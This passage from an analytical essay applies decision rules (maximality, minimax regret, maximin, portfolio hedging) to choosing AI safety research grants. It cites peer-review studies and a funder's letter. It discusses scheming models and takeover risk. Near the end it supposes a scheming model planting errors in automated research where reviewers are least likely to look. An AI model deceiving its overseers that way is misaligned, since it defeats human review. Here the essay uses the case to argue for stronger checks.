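Strict funders can also discourage ambitious work before it starts, if reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease and had 142 accomplished researchers each review 15 of them, assigned at random. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores.

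To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposal had an expected score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that fears about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

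The result depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the penalty was only about a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The adjusted figure also comes from only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the author. Nobody can randomly assign novelty while keeping the rest of a proposal the same, so the most novel proposals may actually have been worse. The study gives some reason to suspect a bias against new ideas but doesn't establish one.

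Its finding about expertise is firmer, because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own field, and the closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems. If AI safety researchers are similar, a funder who asks specialists to list the ways a project could go wrong will get the longest lists for the kinds of work those specialists know best. If the funder treats every item as a veto, expert knowledge of a subject would make it harder to fund.

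Neither study shows that AI safety funders should take more risks. A medical project that fails usually just wastes money, whereas a bad safety method may end up in a product that millions of people use. Citations also measure influence rather than benefit. Research on RLHF is very highly cited, but people still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

### Size, sign and missed opportunities

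Part of the objection confuses a project's size with its sign. Suppose a researcher runs a project at a fraction k of its full size, and its effects shrink in proportion. Then for every probability function Pr in the representor,

EV_Pr(kA) = k × EV_Pr(A).

Since k is positive, the small version is good under exactly the same functions as the full one. For example, a method that gains 60 units or loses 6 is not robustly good, and neither is a version a tenth the size, which gains 6 or loses 0.6. Requiring an action to be better than doing nothing in every scenario therefore gives no reason to make it smaller. There is a reason to do so only if the requirement limits the absolute size of the loss.

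If A is robustly good compared with doing nothing, the expected value of the full project exceeds that of the small version by (1 − k) × EV_Pr(A), which is positive under every probability function. Maximality then rules out the small version, as long as the researcher has no better use for the resources she saves.

This reply works for different sizes of the same project, provided that the effects shrink in proportion. A small demonstration of a new training method might attract no attention outside the field, while a large one starts a commercial race, so the large version could be harmful even if the small one is harmless. The reply also doesn't apply to different kinds of project. The guide to monitoring tools is not a small version of anti-scheming training, and it passes more tests because it changes less about what developers do. DiGiovanni would say that even such cautious options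 are not robust, but most people who look for robust projects use a looser standard, under which the veto still favours the guide.

Rules that count missed opportunities are less favourable to low-impact research. In the earlier comparison, minimax regret selected anti-scheming training because a large possible benefit can justify a smaller possible harm under this rule. But it does not always select the riskier option. Suppose the guide gains 1 unit whatever happens, and a bold project gains 40 units in one scenario and loses 50 in another. The largest regret is 39 units for the guide and 51 for the bold project, so minimax regret selects the guide.

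Which project robust satisficing favours depends on the standard for "good enough". If a project must gain at least 10 units, the guide fails in both scenarios and the bold project passes in one. If a project must only avoid harm, the guide passes in both. A field that sets its standard at "does no harm" will therefore get modest research.

Even maximin can favour high-impact work when people apply it to the state of the world instead of the change that a project makes. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20 percent if models scheme and 2 percent if they don't, and a large project would change these figures to 15 and 3 percent. People who apply maximin to the change will prefer to do nothing, because the project raises the risk by one percentage point if models don't scheme. People who apply it to the resulting risk will approve the project, because it lowers the worst figure from 20 percent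 to 15.

The second way of applying the rule seems closer to what people want when they worry about catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly recommended an absolute threshold because a catastrophe matters whether or not anyone could have prevented it. But this version of the rule would approve the project even if it raised the danger from 2 percent to 14 in the scenario without scheming, because 15 percent would still be the worst figure. With scheming at 25 percent, that project would raise the overall chance of a takeover from 6.5 percent to 14.25. Maximin can therefore recommend very timid or very reckless research, depending on what one measures.

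### Requiring robustness of the whole portfolio

A funder can also require her portfolio as a whole to be robust, rather than each project in it. The 40/60 split between anti-scheming training and oversight research did good in both scenarios, although each project alone did harm in one. MichaelStJules, who took part in the dispute over s-risks, has defended this kind of hedging, in which a donor combines interventions so that one does well where another does badly.

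Hedging could help with the disagreement about whether human survival is good, which work on scheming would not resolve. Suppose that preventing a takeover is worth 20 units if the human future goes well and −5 if it contains enormous cruelty. Work to prevent the worst kinds of suffering is worth 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. A funder who divides her money equally gets 10 units if the future goes well and 1.5 if it does not. Both totals are positive, so she can support work against takeover without deciding which future to expect. But this hedge works only if she isn't also clueless about whether the second project helps when the future is cruel.

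Another benefit of a portfolio is that combining many grants can make overall harm less likely. Suppose each of 20 independent grants has a 10 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 90 percent chance of losing 5. Any one grant will probably do harm, but a single success outweighs 19 failures, since 100 − 19 × 5 = 5. The portfolio therefore does harm only if every grant fails, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or 12 percent. This is the same calculation by which only 12 percent of ambitious projects survived 20 tests, but here it means the portfolio has an 88 percent chance of doing good.

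The calculation fails if the grants succeed and fail together. If all 20 depended on one assumption, such as that people can trust a model's written reasoning, the chance of losing everything would be 90 percent instead of 12. Partial dependence matters too. For n equal grants with the same spread σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the spread of their average result is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

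With 20 independent grants, this is about 0.22σ. With a correlation of only 0.3, it is 0.58σ, and adding more grants could not bring it below 0.55σ. AI safety researchers often test similar models, read the same arguments and rely on the same few companies, so their failures are probably far from independent. A funder who wants a robust portfolio should care more about funding work that rests on different assumptions than about the number of grants.

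Irreversible harms also limit how far grants can be judged as a portfolio. Gains from other grants can make up for a wasted year or a misleading benchmark, but not for human extinction. If each of 20 grants had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a permanent disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18 percent, and adding more grants would increase it. A strict test for each project makes sense for irreversible harms, while looking at the portfolio is enough for harms that people can notice and repair. Cases like RLHF are difficult because the possible harm is a small, unmeasurable contribution to an irreversible event.

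Spreading grants across a portfolio also doesn't make harm acceptable to the people who suffer it. If a badly contained test damages an outsider's systems, the outsider gains little from knowing that the funder's other grants did well.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes roughly this kind of portfolio. The organisation has no single account of how to make AI go well, so it is diversifying its grants and supporting work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". Its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. It is also preparing separate projects in case very powerful AI arrives soon.

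In the same letter, the organisation takes pride in bets that looked speculative at the time. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project. The programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 in each cohort. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

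These two policies are consistent if "speculative" means unlikely to succeed and "robustly good" means unlikely to do harm. A small training programme could easily have come to nothing, and it was hard to see how it would cause a disaster. But many of its alumni now work at the largest AI companies, and someone who thinks safety staff help those companies move faster could count that against it. The letter measures the programme's success by careers, which are much easier to count than changes in the risk of catastrophe. Its standard of "many different futures" is also looser than requiring an action to be good under every reasonable assignment of probabilities, and probably more useful for a funder with hundreds of decisions to make.

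### When AI systems can do the safe work

Robust but modest projects may lose much of their value if AI systems can soon do them. Coefficient Giving noted in March 2026 that AI systems were beginning to do substantial parts of engineering work, including helping to build a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer. Much routine alignment research is similar engineering, such as running a known test on a new model or repeating an experiment with different settings.

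Suppose the guide to monitoring tools is worth 1 unit for every year that people have it, or 10 units over ten years. If an AI system would otherwise write an equally good guide six months from now, a researcher who writes it today adds only half a unit. A project that no AI system could do for five years would add ten times as much, even if it were no more useful in any given year. The value lost by choosing safe and routine work therefore rises as automation improves. Minimax regret includes this loss, but a rule against harm does not.

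Timing can reverse this. If a company will decide in the next six months how to monitor its most dangerous model, having the guide during those months may be worth more than having it for the nine years that follow. Before dismissing a routine project because a machine will be able to do it later, a researcher has to ask whether anybody needs the result sooner.

Automation also makes some unglamorous human work, such as reviewing, more valuable. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 research results, 5 percent of which contain serious errors, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the bad results. Five will get through. If the systems produce 10,000 results and reviewers catch the same share, 50 will get through, and reviewers with more to read will probably do worse. If one scheming model wrote all the results, its errors would be where reviewers were least likely to look, and diversifying its projects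 would not remove their common cause.

This is a reason for people to work on checking automated research before they depend on it. The value of such work grows with the amount of research that passes through the checks, though it may look modest beside a new theory of alignment. It could also do harm, since better checks could lead a company to hand over more of its research to AI than it should. These considerations are also hard to turn into grants. Coefficient Giving admits that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding it.
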